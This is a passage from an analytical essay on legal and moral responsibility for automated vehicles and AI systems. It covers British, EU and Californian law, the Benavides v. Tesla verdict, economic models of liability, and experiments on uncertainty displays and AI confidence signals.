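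The immunity covers criminal offences, not claims for compensation, and it does not excuse her for being drunk or unlicensed. It also ends when the time allowed for responding to a takeover request from the vehicle runs out. But the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to set rules for these requests. As far as reasonably practicable, the rules must ensure that she can perceive the request and has enough time to prepare and take control, and that the vehicle keeps driving safely in the meantime. The vehicle must also deal safely with the situation if she never responds. If it fails to do so and an offence results, she keeps her immunity.

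Someone who takes over in time is still protected from the consequences of what the vehicle did earlier, unless her own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. So if the vehicle hands her control two seconds before an unavoidable collision, a court has to consider what a competent driver could have done in that time.

To rely on the immunity, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no takeover deadline had passed, which will probably require the vehicle's data. If she argues that the vehicle failed to deal safely with the missed deadline, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. Prosecutors must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt.

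Each vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer, with general responsibility for keeping it safe and legal when it drives itself. If the vehicle commits a traffic offence, the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government can also require the company to name an individual, with their consent, who is responsible for the information the company gives it. This person resembles Champagne and Tonkens's signer, but does not answer for every crash. A vehicle with nobody in a position to drive it also needs a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during the journey.

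The Act would not help the delivery driver. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The delivery driver has to watch the road, so her van fails the test and the law treats her as its driver. Uber's safety driver would have been in the same position. The Act gives immunity to people who rarely have to intervene, but those who supervise less capable automation can still be prosecuted. Courts may still acquit a driver who was careful and had no chance to stop.

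The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law in May 2024, but its sections on immunity did not take effect immediately. In June 2025 the British government said it planned to implement the Act fully from the second half of 2027.

### The European Union and California

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

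Injured people must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes this if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

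A third party's mistake does not reduce what a manufacturer owes a victim. If a defect in a van and the driver's inattention together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer is liable to the pedestrian for the full damage, though national law may let it recover part of that amount from the driver. A court can reduce the payment if the injured person was at fault.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, damage to data not used for work, and the financial losses that follow from any of these. It would not compensate the executive in Matthias's example, who missed a meeting because of a lift. The directive is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a victim would have to rely on national law to sue an organisation that merely operates a defective van.

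The EU's AI Act regulates how firms design and use AI, and authorities enforce it with fines. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

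In a region beyond human control, however, operators may be unable to override the system or stop it in time. Article 14 can partly accommodate this, because it allows for safeguards inside the system and requires oversight measures to suit the risk and the system's autonomy. But a provider could still give operators information and a stop button without checking whether they can use them in time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and working context cause people to over-rely on AI.

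The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries.

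In California, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the copy of *California AB 316* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the date the law took effect.

A firm in California can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the machine acted on its own. But defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. An injured person who sues for negligence must still prove carelessness, so Matthias's responsibility gap may reappear as a dispute over what was foreseeable. The law also applies to people who only use AI. The delivery driver could not blame the van's autonomy, though she could argue that nothing she did caused the crash.

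| Law | Main effect | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* | Immunity for the user-in-charge, duties for an authorised company | Enacted, with full implementation planned from the second half of 2027 |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Easier proof, and liability for defective software | Applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI must allow effective human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
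| California AB 316 | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami had to divide responsibility between a driver and a carmaker in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to watch the road. According to Insurance Journal (2026), McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

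McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. At 62 miles an hour, an attentive driver needs about 90 metres to stop on a dry road. The intersection also had a stop sign, so a driver watching the road should already have been slowing down. McGee lost control mainly because he looked away.

Angulo and Benavides's family argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

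- Geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road.
- A camera that checked whether he was watching the road.
- Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Compensatory damages cover the victims' losses, and punitive damages punish the defendant. Tesla owes only its 33 per cent share of the compensatory damages.

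| Damages | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensatory damages | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent share | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total that Tesla owes | $242.6 million |

Tesla's share is $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The two sides also disagree about a pre-trial agreement limiting punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. According to Michigan Public (2025), Tesla says the limit depends on its own share, which would reduce its total bill to about $172 million. The plaintiffs say it depends on all $129 million in compensatory damages, which would set the limit at $387 million and leave the jury's award intact.

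In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict because she thought the evidence more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

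The Chamber, a business federation, argues in its brief supporting Tesla that the three features were not standard in 2019, that consumers would not have expected them and that braking for roadside objects could have caused false alarms. This argument deserves weight because Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the firm made it. But a feature can be feasible before it is standard. Since 2017, General Motors had offered a driver-facing camera and restricted its Super Cruise system to mapped motorways.

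It is harder for the plaintiffs to show that these features would have prevented the crash. A geofence would have switched Autopilot off, but McGee might still have reached for his phone. That depends on whether Autopilot made him more willing to look away, which is plausible given how people behave when they monitor automation.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held McGee mainly responsible. That does not follow from the percentages alone, since a company can behave very badly and still cause less than half of a harm. The Chamber objects more directly that Florida law does not allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that complied with all applicable industry standards. The appeals court will have to decide whether that is right about both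 the law and Tesla's conduct.

Under the EU directive, a court could not have used McGee's fault to reduce Tesla's liability to the victims. Tesla would have owed them full compensation, although European courts usually award much less for such injuries than American courts do and rarely add punitive damages.

### Who can prevent harm most cheaply?

Economists judge liability rules partly by how well they prevent harm. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if she fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the 1970s the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can best compare the costs of accidents with those of avoiding them and act on the result.

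Suppose crashes involving one self-steering van cause an average of $1,000 of harm a year. Extra vigilance by the driver would cost her $200 in effort and prevent $100 of harm. A redesign would cost the designer $300 a year and prevent $600.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Vigilance only | $200 | $900 | $1,100 |
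| Redesign only | $300 | $400 | $700 |
| Both | $500 | $300 | $800 |

If the driver has to pay for all the harm, being more vigilant raises her expected costs from $1,000 to $1,100, so she doesn't do it. The designer pays nothing for crashes and has no financial reason to redesign the van, so the harm stays at $1,000. If the designer has to pay instead, redesigning the van cuts its costs from $1,000 to $700, and the harm falls to $400, which is $600 less than when the driver pays.

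In a region beyond human control, the driver's vigilance doesn't prevent harm. Making her liable there can only make her worse off or encourage her to quit. She may also be unable to pay for a serious crash, which makes the threat of liability even less effective.

The answer reverses if the driver has the better precaution. Suppose vigilance still costs $200 but prevents $500 of harm, while the redesign costs $700 and prevents $600. Vigilance now saves $300 more than it costs, but the redesign costs $100 more than it saves. A liable designer would therefore skip the redesign and leave the harm at $1,000, while a liable driver would stay vigilant and reduce it to $500. These figures might fit a simple driving aid on an open road, where an attentive driver has plenty of time to brake.

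Whether the redesign is worthwhile also depends on how many vans the firm sells. If it costs $3 million a year regardless of sales, that is $300 per van for 10,000 vans but $3,000 per van for 1,000. If it prevents $600 of harm per van, it is worthwhile above 5,000 vans. This favours holding designers of widely used systems liable, though a small manufacturer may do better to restrict where its vans can drive.

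If vigilance and redesign are both worthwhile, putting all the liability on one party discourages the other from taking care. Courts often divide the damages instead, but this can also fail. Suppose the driver always pays 67 per cent and the designer 33 per cent, as the jury divided responsibility in *Benavides*. With the original figures, the redesign saves the designer only 33 per cent of $600, or $198, which is less than its $300 cost. Vigilance saves the driver $67, which is less than its $200 cost, so neither party acts. The redesign would pay for itself only if the designer bore at least half the harm.

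Punitive damages can correct this or go too far. Tesla's total bill is about 1.9 times the full compensatory damages in the case. A designer that expected to pay 1.9 times the harm in every crash would spend up to $1,140 on a redesign that prevents $600 of harm, and might drop a useful feature to avoid the risk. The Chamber calls this kind of burden an "innovation tax". But many injured people never sue or cannot prove their case. If only about 53 per cent of the harm led to payment, a firm that paid 1.9 times the damages each time would, on average, bear roughly the full cost of the harm it caused.

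In theory, the parties could also correct a bad rule by contract. If the delivery company were liable, it could pay the designer any amount between $300 and $600 for the redesign, and both would gain. A company that buys thousands of vans might negotiate such a deal, but a driver could not, and pedestrians have no contract with anyone involved.

These figures assume that everyone knows the costs and the harm in advance. With a new system, the designer may know only roughly how often it will fail, and the driver may know nothing. The designer usually learns more from a fleet of vans than any driver does from one, which is another reason to make the designer liable.

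### Insurance and no-fault compensation

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer compensates the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims do not have to prove that the software was defective, or wait for a court to decide, before they get money for medical care. The dispute over the software passes to companies that can afford experts. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as building on this arrangement.

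Insurance can weaken the incentive to prevent harm, a problem economists call moral hazard. If a safer redesign of the van costs its designer $300 and the insurance premium stays at $1,000 either way, the redesign saves the designer nothing. If the insurer cuts the premium to $400 after the redesign, the designer gains $300. Insurance therefore preserves the incentive only if the insurer can tell which designs are safer and charges less for them. Insurers can do this well for ordinary drivers, who have long claims histories, but much less well for new software that may change with every update.

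No-fault schemes go further by paying victims regardless of who caused the harm or whether anyone was to blame. New Zealand has had one for accidental injuries since 1974, and in return it generally bars injured people from suing for compensatory damages. Such a scheme suits accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The EU directive allows member states to use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when victims cannot recover from anyone under its rules. A scheme could therefore cover victims whose claims fail because of the development-risks defence.

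A shared fund can weaken the incentive to prevent harm more than insurance does. Suppose 100 designers share the cost of a fund equally. If one of them spends $300 on a redesign that prevents $600 of harm, its own contribution falls by only $6, because all 100 share the saving. A fund can avoid this by charging more to firms with worse safety records, or by recovering money from those that hid a known hazard.

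However, safety records are a poor guide to rare disasters. Boeing's autothrottle fault contributed to only one crash in the reports that the Dutch Safety Board listed over a decade. A levy based on crashes alone would have given Boeing little reason to fix the fault before 2009. To prompt earlier fixes, a fund would also have to charge firms for near misses, but firms might then report fewer of them. An independent regulator that can inspect vehicle data and withdraw a licence would depend less on what firms choose to report.

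## Does disclosing uncertainty reduce the operator's responsibility?

Suppose the designer admits in the delivery van's manual that it does not know how reliably the van's sensors detect stationary cars in fog. The designer adds that when visibility falls to 60 metres, nobody can stop in time from 30 metres per second. One morning the van enters a fog bank at that speed and hits a broken-down car. At the inquiry, the driver's lawyer cites the passage to show that she could not have stopped, while the delivery company's lawyer cites it to show that she knew the danger and drove on.

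The page is an uncertainty disclosure, a statement to operators or others of what is not known about a system's behaviour or limits. Grote expects such information to relieve operators of some responsibility, but the company's lawyer is using the page to increase the operator's responsibility.

### The case for relief and the case for blame

If a designer writes down where the driver's control ends, the driver's lawyer can argue that the designer has admitted it cannot rely on her beyond that point. The designer must then protect other road users in some other way, or justify selling the van without doing so. The disclosure also helps the driver if an expert witness claims in hindsight that a good driver would have coped. Without it, she would have little evidence to the contrary.

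The company's lawyer can argue that knowledge creates duties. Someone who drives a heavy lorry onto a weak bridge has an excuse if nobody warned her, but not if she passed a sign giving the weight limit. Likewise, a driver who has read about the fog can't say she didn't know. According to Marsden's summary of the 2011 workshop, training may serve to transfer liability. A company could train its drivers for fog and then blame every crash in fog on their failure to apply the training, even if it gave them no better chance of stopping.

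Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) describe a similar problem in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. They argue that when AI systems explain their decisions afterwards, the explanations may make it harder to trace responsibility back to the people who built the systems, although many people hope they will make it easier. A system that gives reasons can look like an agent that deserves blame, and a person who receives reasons can look more in control than she is. If a bank's algorithm refuses someone a loan and explains that she has too little collateral, she understands the decision better but still cannot get the loan.

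Lima and colleagues write mainly about people subject to a decision, like the loan applicant. They discuss operators only briefly, noting that operators may absorb responsibility from designers because they are closer to the harm. They also did not run an experiment of their own to test their argument about how people are likely to react. But the argument applies easily to the driver, since the page about fog explains why she cannot stop but does not shorten her stopping distance.

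The two lawyers are talking about different moments. A disclosure can help the driver understand and predict what the van will do, but it cannot give her influence over the van. When the broken-down car appeared 60 metres ahead, she could not influence whether the van hit it, so she was not to blame for failing to stop, whether or not she had read the page. A minute earlier, she may have been able to slow down, but without the page she might not have known that she needed to. The page supplied that knowledge, so she may be answerable for entering the fog too fast.

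Disclosure therefore increases an operator's responsibility only for actions that it makes possible. Grote is right about what happens beyond the limit, but knowing the limit gives an operator a duty not to cross it carelessly.

### A disclaimer, a map of limits and a live signal

Suppose the van approaches the fog bank at 30 metres per second, and its sensors have no greater range in fog than the driver's eyes. By the braking formula, an attentive driver can stop within 60 metres only at speeds up to about 21 metres per second, or 76 kilometres an hour. A driver who needs 5 seconds to react would have to slow to about 10.5 metres per second.

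The least informative disclosure is a general disclaimer, such as an on-screen notice that automated driving can make mistakes. It is as true on a clear road as in fog, so it doesn't help the operator decide what to do in either situation, and it should make almost no difference to their responsibility. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people who see the same AI disclaimer repeatedly may stop noticing it, or may take it as a sign of the system's self-awareness and trust the system more.

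The page in the manual documents a known limit, so a driver who has read it can slow down before the fog begins. To do that, she needs to see the fog in time, judge the visibility roughly and be allowed to arrive late. If all of these conditions are met and she still enters the fog at 30 metres per second, it is fair to hold her accountable. If the company fixed the van's speed, or penalises drivers for late deliveries, she could not safely use what she had read. The company also had the page, and it had more options than she did because it could have checked the forecast and kept the van off the road that morning.

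The value of a live signal that the system is unsure depends on how early the driver receives it. If she takes 5 seconds to respond and then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, she travels 150 metres before braking and another 115 while slowing to 21 metres per second, a total of 265 metres. If the van receives a fog report from other vehicles and warns her 300 metres before the fog, she has just enough room. If it warns her only when its own camera can no longer detect the road, she travels 265 metres through the fog before she reaches a speed from which she could stop.

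The late signal is accurate, but it should not count against her. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act applies similar reasoning to takeover requests.

### Experiments with uncertainty displays in cars

Several early experiments with driving simulators suggest that live signals of a car's uncertainty can help drivers. In 2013 Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers use an automated car in simulated snow. One group saw seven bars on the instrument panel that showed how well the car could cope, and the other saw none. The drivers with the bars trusted the car less and took over faster when they had to, though they spent more time looking away from the road.

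Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simpler signal, an uncertain face that appeared in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers with this signal had more time left before a collision than drivers without it. They also knew more about the car's fallibility, yet gave it higher trust ratings.

Trust fell in one experiment and rose in the other, although the signal made drivers safer or quicker in both. This suggests that the goal should be for drivers to trust the car more when it is reliable and less when it is not, rather than to trust it less on average. Heesen and Baumann (2013), in *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles*, likewise found that drivers understood the system more accurately with uncertainty information than with conventional alarms, and that their trust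 was better adjusted to the system.

Kunze and colleagues put 34 participants in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour while they searched for targets on a tablet. Visibility varied with the fog, from about 90 metres to a kilometre. For some participants, the instrument panel showed a beating heart and its rate, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. Late in the 20-minute drive, the car signalled the participants to take over because a stationary vehicle was ahead and another car was passing on the right. They had seven seconds before they would hit the stationary vehicle.

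| Average result | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time left before a collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to take over | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

Drivers with the display steered less abruptly and kept a larger margin, probably because they already knew what was around them. Both differences were statistically reliable, but the difference in takeover time could easily be due to chance. As the fog thickened, drivers with the display moved about 22 per cent of their viewing time from the tablet to the road, the instruments and the display. Their trust fell in fog and rose in clear air, while the other group's trust hardly changed.

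However, all participants received a takeover request. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 220 metres in seven seconds, more than twice as far as anyone could see in the thickest fog. The simulated car had therefore detected a vehicle that its driver could not see. The experiment shows that an uncertainty display prepares people for a good warning, but not that it would save them if the sensors missed the obstacle.

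Drivers who used the display also reported more effort and completed fewer searches, even in clear air. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12 per cent of their time looking at the display, which left less time for the road. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep checking the display on long, uneventful journeys, and cite earlier work in which people who watched such displays for a long time missed changes. They suggest displays that drivers can notice without looking directly at them. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) evaluates another approach, which puts the information in the driver's view of the road.

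People may also learn to ignore the signal because it is usually a false alarm. Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 is dangerous, and the van signals uncertainty in 95 per cent of dangerous minutes and 5 per cent of safe ones. The driver then gets a signal about every 20 minutes, and only about one signal in 527 comes in a dangerous minute. If she stops reacting, she has learned to do so from the way the designer built the system. Telling a court that she "ignored a warning" would be misleading unless the court also learned how many warnings had been false.

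### AI systems that state their confidence

Chatbots such as ChatGPT usually carry a general disclaimer. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of disclaimer with more specific information. They showed 500 American adults five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes", while the other groups first read cards that explained particular risks and gave examples.

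The cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health reduced it more than general ones. But they did not make readers more confident about when to use the chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the disclaimer group, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who knew more about AI, those who saw the cards did become more confident than those who saw only the disclaimer, while people who knew less mainly lost trust. The cards also made participants less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

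The experiment measured participants' confidence about when to rely on a chatbot, not their skill at judging this. Still, an operator who reads that a system is risky but remains unsure when to use it has not received the kind of information Grote has in mind. It would be unfair to treat her as though she knew the system's limits.

Chatbots can also give the equivalent of a live signal by stating how confident they are in each answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several forms of this signal on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, accompanied by a label for high or low confidence, a confidence figure of 85 or 30 per cent, sources, or nothing. The type of signal had small effects on trust, and these effects largely disappeared once participants learned whether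 the answer was correct.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people and found that they disagreed about what a chatbot's "confidence" meant. Some thought a confidence score of 85 per cent was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its work, so she didn't need to. If a nurse ignores a confidence score of 30 per cent, her employer cannot fairly claim that she knew the risk unless the employer has explained what the number means.

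People respond to stated certainty, though not always for the better. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, and this affected them more than whether its advice was correct. The type of explanation did not affect their confidence.

Other evidence on AI systems that express uncertainty is mixed. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" led people to check answers themselves and rely less on wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's suggestions, but no more accurate. It also discusses an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing the AI's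 confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

These results are compatible if only some of the experiments gave people a better source to turn to. Driving in fog is like Zhang's experiment, because fog obscures the road for the driver as well as the camera. A signal to take over then gives the task to someone no better equipped for it. If the automation is instead unsure because roadworks have left two sets of lane markings, the driver may see at a glance which to follow.

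Zhang and Hußmann, in *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, argue that making a system more transparent does not help much if its user remains a passive supervisor. Most drivers don't know how their car's brakes work, and don't mind because the brakes are reliable. A program that sorts email by a few simple rules is easy to understand, but its user still has to check for misfiled messages. Zhang and Hußmann recommend giving people ways to steer the system or correct part of its output. For the van, that might be a button the driver could press as soon as the signal appeared, to make the van slow down and leave a larger gap.

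### Whom people blame after a warning

Few experiments have tested whether disclosing uncertainty changes whom people blame, and the results depend on who receives the information. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), clinicians considered scenarios involving an AI agent that issues prescriptions. When the agent referred a case to a clinician who agreed with it, respondents assigned that clinician slightly more responsibility if the AI had shown low confidence rather than high confidence. When the AI acted without referring the case, they assigned more responsibility to the organisation behind it if the AI had been highly confident.

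This supports the view that knowledge creates duties, at least when the person has a real chance to act. A clinician who sees that the AI is unsure can examine the patient's records before agreeing. The information that helps her also depends on why the AI is unsure. The clinicians preferred to see the patient's data with no recommendation when the uncertainty came from missing knowledge, and competing options with confidence scores when it came from random variation.

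Mock jurors responded differently in an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. They asked 1,334 American adults to consider a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells AI for radiology. Some jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The brain bleed results combine AZmed's figures with one from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

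| What the jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It also missed the bleed, and 1% of its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |
| It found the bleed, but half of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% |

Both error rates helped the radiologist, perhaps for different reasons. If half of an AI's warnings are false, overruling one is more reasonable. The bleed was probably hard to see if an AI that rarely misses anything also missed it. But here it was the jurors who learned the error rates. A radiologist who knows an error rate beforehand might use it to decide which scans to recheck, and jurors might then expect more of her. For the van's driver, the most useful disclosure at trial may be the van's record of false alarms.

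### What the designer should have known

Telling the driver about fog can fulfil the designer's duty to inform her. But the page containing the warning is also evidence that the designer knew about the danger, and a victim's lawyer could use it to show that the crash was foreseeable. Whether the disclosure helps or harms the designer's case should depend on what else the designer could have done. If the van can measure visibility, engineers could program it to slow to 21 metres per second in fog. The page would then show that the designer knowingly left drivers to deal with a danger it could have removed. If no available sensor can measure visibility well enough, telling the delivery company to keep the van off the road when fog is likely may be a reasonable precaution.

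A firm that documents a danger but does not clearly disclose it can be in a worse position than one that does, because there is written evidence that it knew and it cannot show that it properly informed anyone who could act on the danger. Albiston, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, note that makers of self-driving cars have documented cases in which their systems struggled with crossing traffic at junctions. The firms have often not explained this limit clearly enough for drivers to stay alert and know when to intervene.

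A designer might try to avoid this by never testing the van in fog, so that it can truthfully claim ignorance. Philosophers call ignorance culpable if a person is to blame for not knowing. Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* gives the example of a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He means well, but he would have known the danger if he had kept up with the medical journals. If he is to blame for the harm, it is because he failed to read them.

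Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is culpable. Gideon Rosen argues that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if the ignorance stems from something they knew at the time to be wrong. On his view, engineers who skip the fog tests because they fear the results are culpable, but engineers who never thought of fog may not be. Negligence law is stricter, because courts ask what a reasonably careful firm would have found out. That standard is better for a company that sells vehicles, because its customers cannot run the tests themselves and a firm that doesn't think of fog has probably not looked hard for dangers.

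An admission of uncertainty is therefore worth more if the firm explains what it did to find out. A firm might say "We do not know how the van behaves in fog" after a year of testing that left some failures unexplained, or after no testing at all. The firm that tested has done much of what anyone could ask, while the firm that did not is close to admitting fault. Nobody had measured how long the warning flag from Schiaparelli's sensor would last, so if its engineers had admitted that they did not know, they would have been in the same position as the firm that had not tested.

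### Warnings do not excuse an unsafe design

American law has moved away from the idea that a clear warning is enough. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises the law for courts, said that a seller could assume people would read and follow a warning, so a product that was safe when they did was not defective. The institute rejected this approach in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* of 1998. Its commentary says that warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design. If a firm can reasonably design out a risk, it must do so rather than rely on a warning, because some users never see a warning, pay no attention to it or have too little reason to follow it.

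Courts do not have to follow the Restatement, but many do. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel despite a label warning him not to, and the tyre exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the jury's finding that the tyre was defective, because the manufacturer could have used a safer design. If no reasonable safer design exists, however, a good warning may be all the law requires.

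The EU's revised Product Liability Directive leads to a similar result. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and courts consider its instructions and labelling when they decide this. But according to the directive's preamble, warnings are not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. The directive also prevents manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to injured people.

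These rules make particular sense for automated vehicles, because a warning to the driver does not protect the people she might hit. The family in the broken-down car never saw the manual or agreed to the risk, and the driver could not accept that risk for them, even if she fully understood the manual. However, if she was injured after ignoring a clear warning that she could have followed, a court may reduce her own compensation.

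### How fear of liability discourages candour

Fear of liability encourages firms to publish general disclaimers, the kind of disclosure that helps operators least. Admitting a specific danger gives a victim's lawyer evidence that the firm knew about it, while a general disclaimer gives the lawyer almost nothing because every product can fail. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, some participants felt that companies used disclaimers to deflect blame.

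Suppose a designer finds that its vans will cause $20 million of harm in fog. If it says nothing, victims can prove their claims for only 30 per cent of that harm, so the designer expects to pay $6 million. If it warns its customers, some of them avoid fog and the harm falls to $15 million. But the warning makes the danger easier to prove, so victims recover 80 per cent and the designer expects to pay $12 million. Disclosure therefore prevents $5 million of harm but raises the designer's expected payment by $6 million.

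A penalty for concealment can reverse this. Suppose the firm must pay $60 million in total if investigators discover that it knew and kept quiet. If the chance of discovery is q, the expected cost of silence in millions of dollars is:

6(1 − q) + 60q = 6 + 54q

This exceeds the $12 million cost of disclosure when q is greater than one in nine. However, a penalty that applies only to firms that knew about a danger rewards firms that avoid finding out, so a regulator also needs to require tests in foreseeable conditions such as fog and treat a missing test as a failure in itself.

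Another option is to restrict how courts use an admission. Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person cannot use a safety measure the firm took after the injury to prove negligence or a product defect. If the designer adds a fog warning after the first crash, the first victim cannot use it as proof of fault. But the rule does not stop a second victim, hit by the van after the warning appears, from using it, so the firm still has some reason to hesitate before adding one. Extending the protection to every warning would go too far, because a firm could then publish a known flaw, leave it in place and keep the best evidence out of court.

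Operators also have reasons to stay silent. A driver who reports that she nearly crashed in fog may be admitting that she drove too fast. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs, removes names from reports to protect the people who file them. The aviation regulator generally imposes no penalty on someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system has encouraged many reports, but it suits near misses better than crashes, because crash victims need to know who did what.

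If regulators required every designer to publish a map of limits in the same format, an honest firm would no longer look worse than its competitors just for admitting that its system has limits. Grote's premise that every complex system is only partly controllable supports such a rule, because a regulator who accepted it would treat a blank page under "fog" as a reason to ask for the test results.

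## Who answers for a system its developers cannot fully control?

A designer can test a van in fog and publish the results, but they may no longer apply if the van keeps learning. Suppose the delivery company's drivers are often behind schedule and press the accelerator whenever the van slows down early for traffic. The software treats each press as a correction, and over six months it learns to brake later. Eventually it brakes too late and hits a queue of cars. The designer decided that the van should learn but never saw the drivers' corrections. The drivers had not been told that they were training the van.

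Learning systems weaken the case for simply moving accountability from operators to designers. Grote and colleagues call AI the first technology that people fundamentally reshape by using it, which makes developers and users depend on each other. A developer may have to answer for biases that come from data it did not create. Firms that supply the data or rent out large models over the internet may also be involved.

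Developers may also be unable to explain or fix what they have built. After Google's image software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company reportedly stopped it from using that label. Outsiders could not tell whether the engineers could not find a better solution or lacked the resources to look for one. A firm has a better excuse in the first case.

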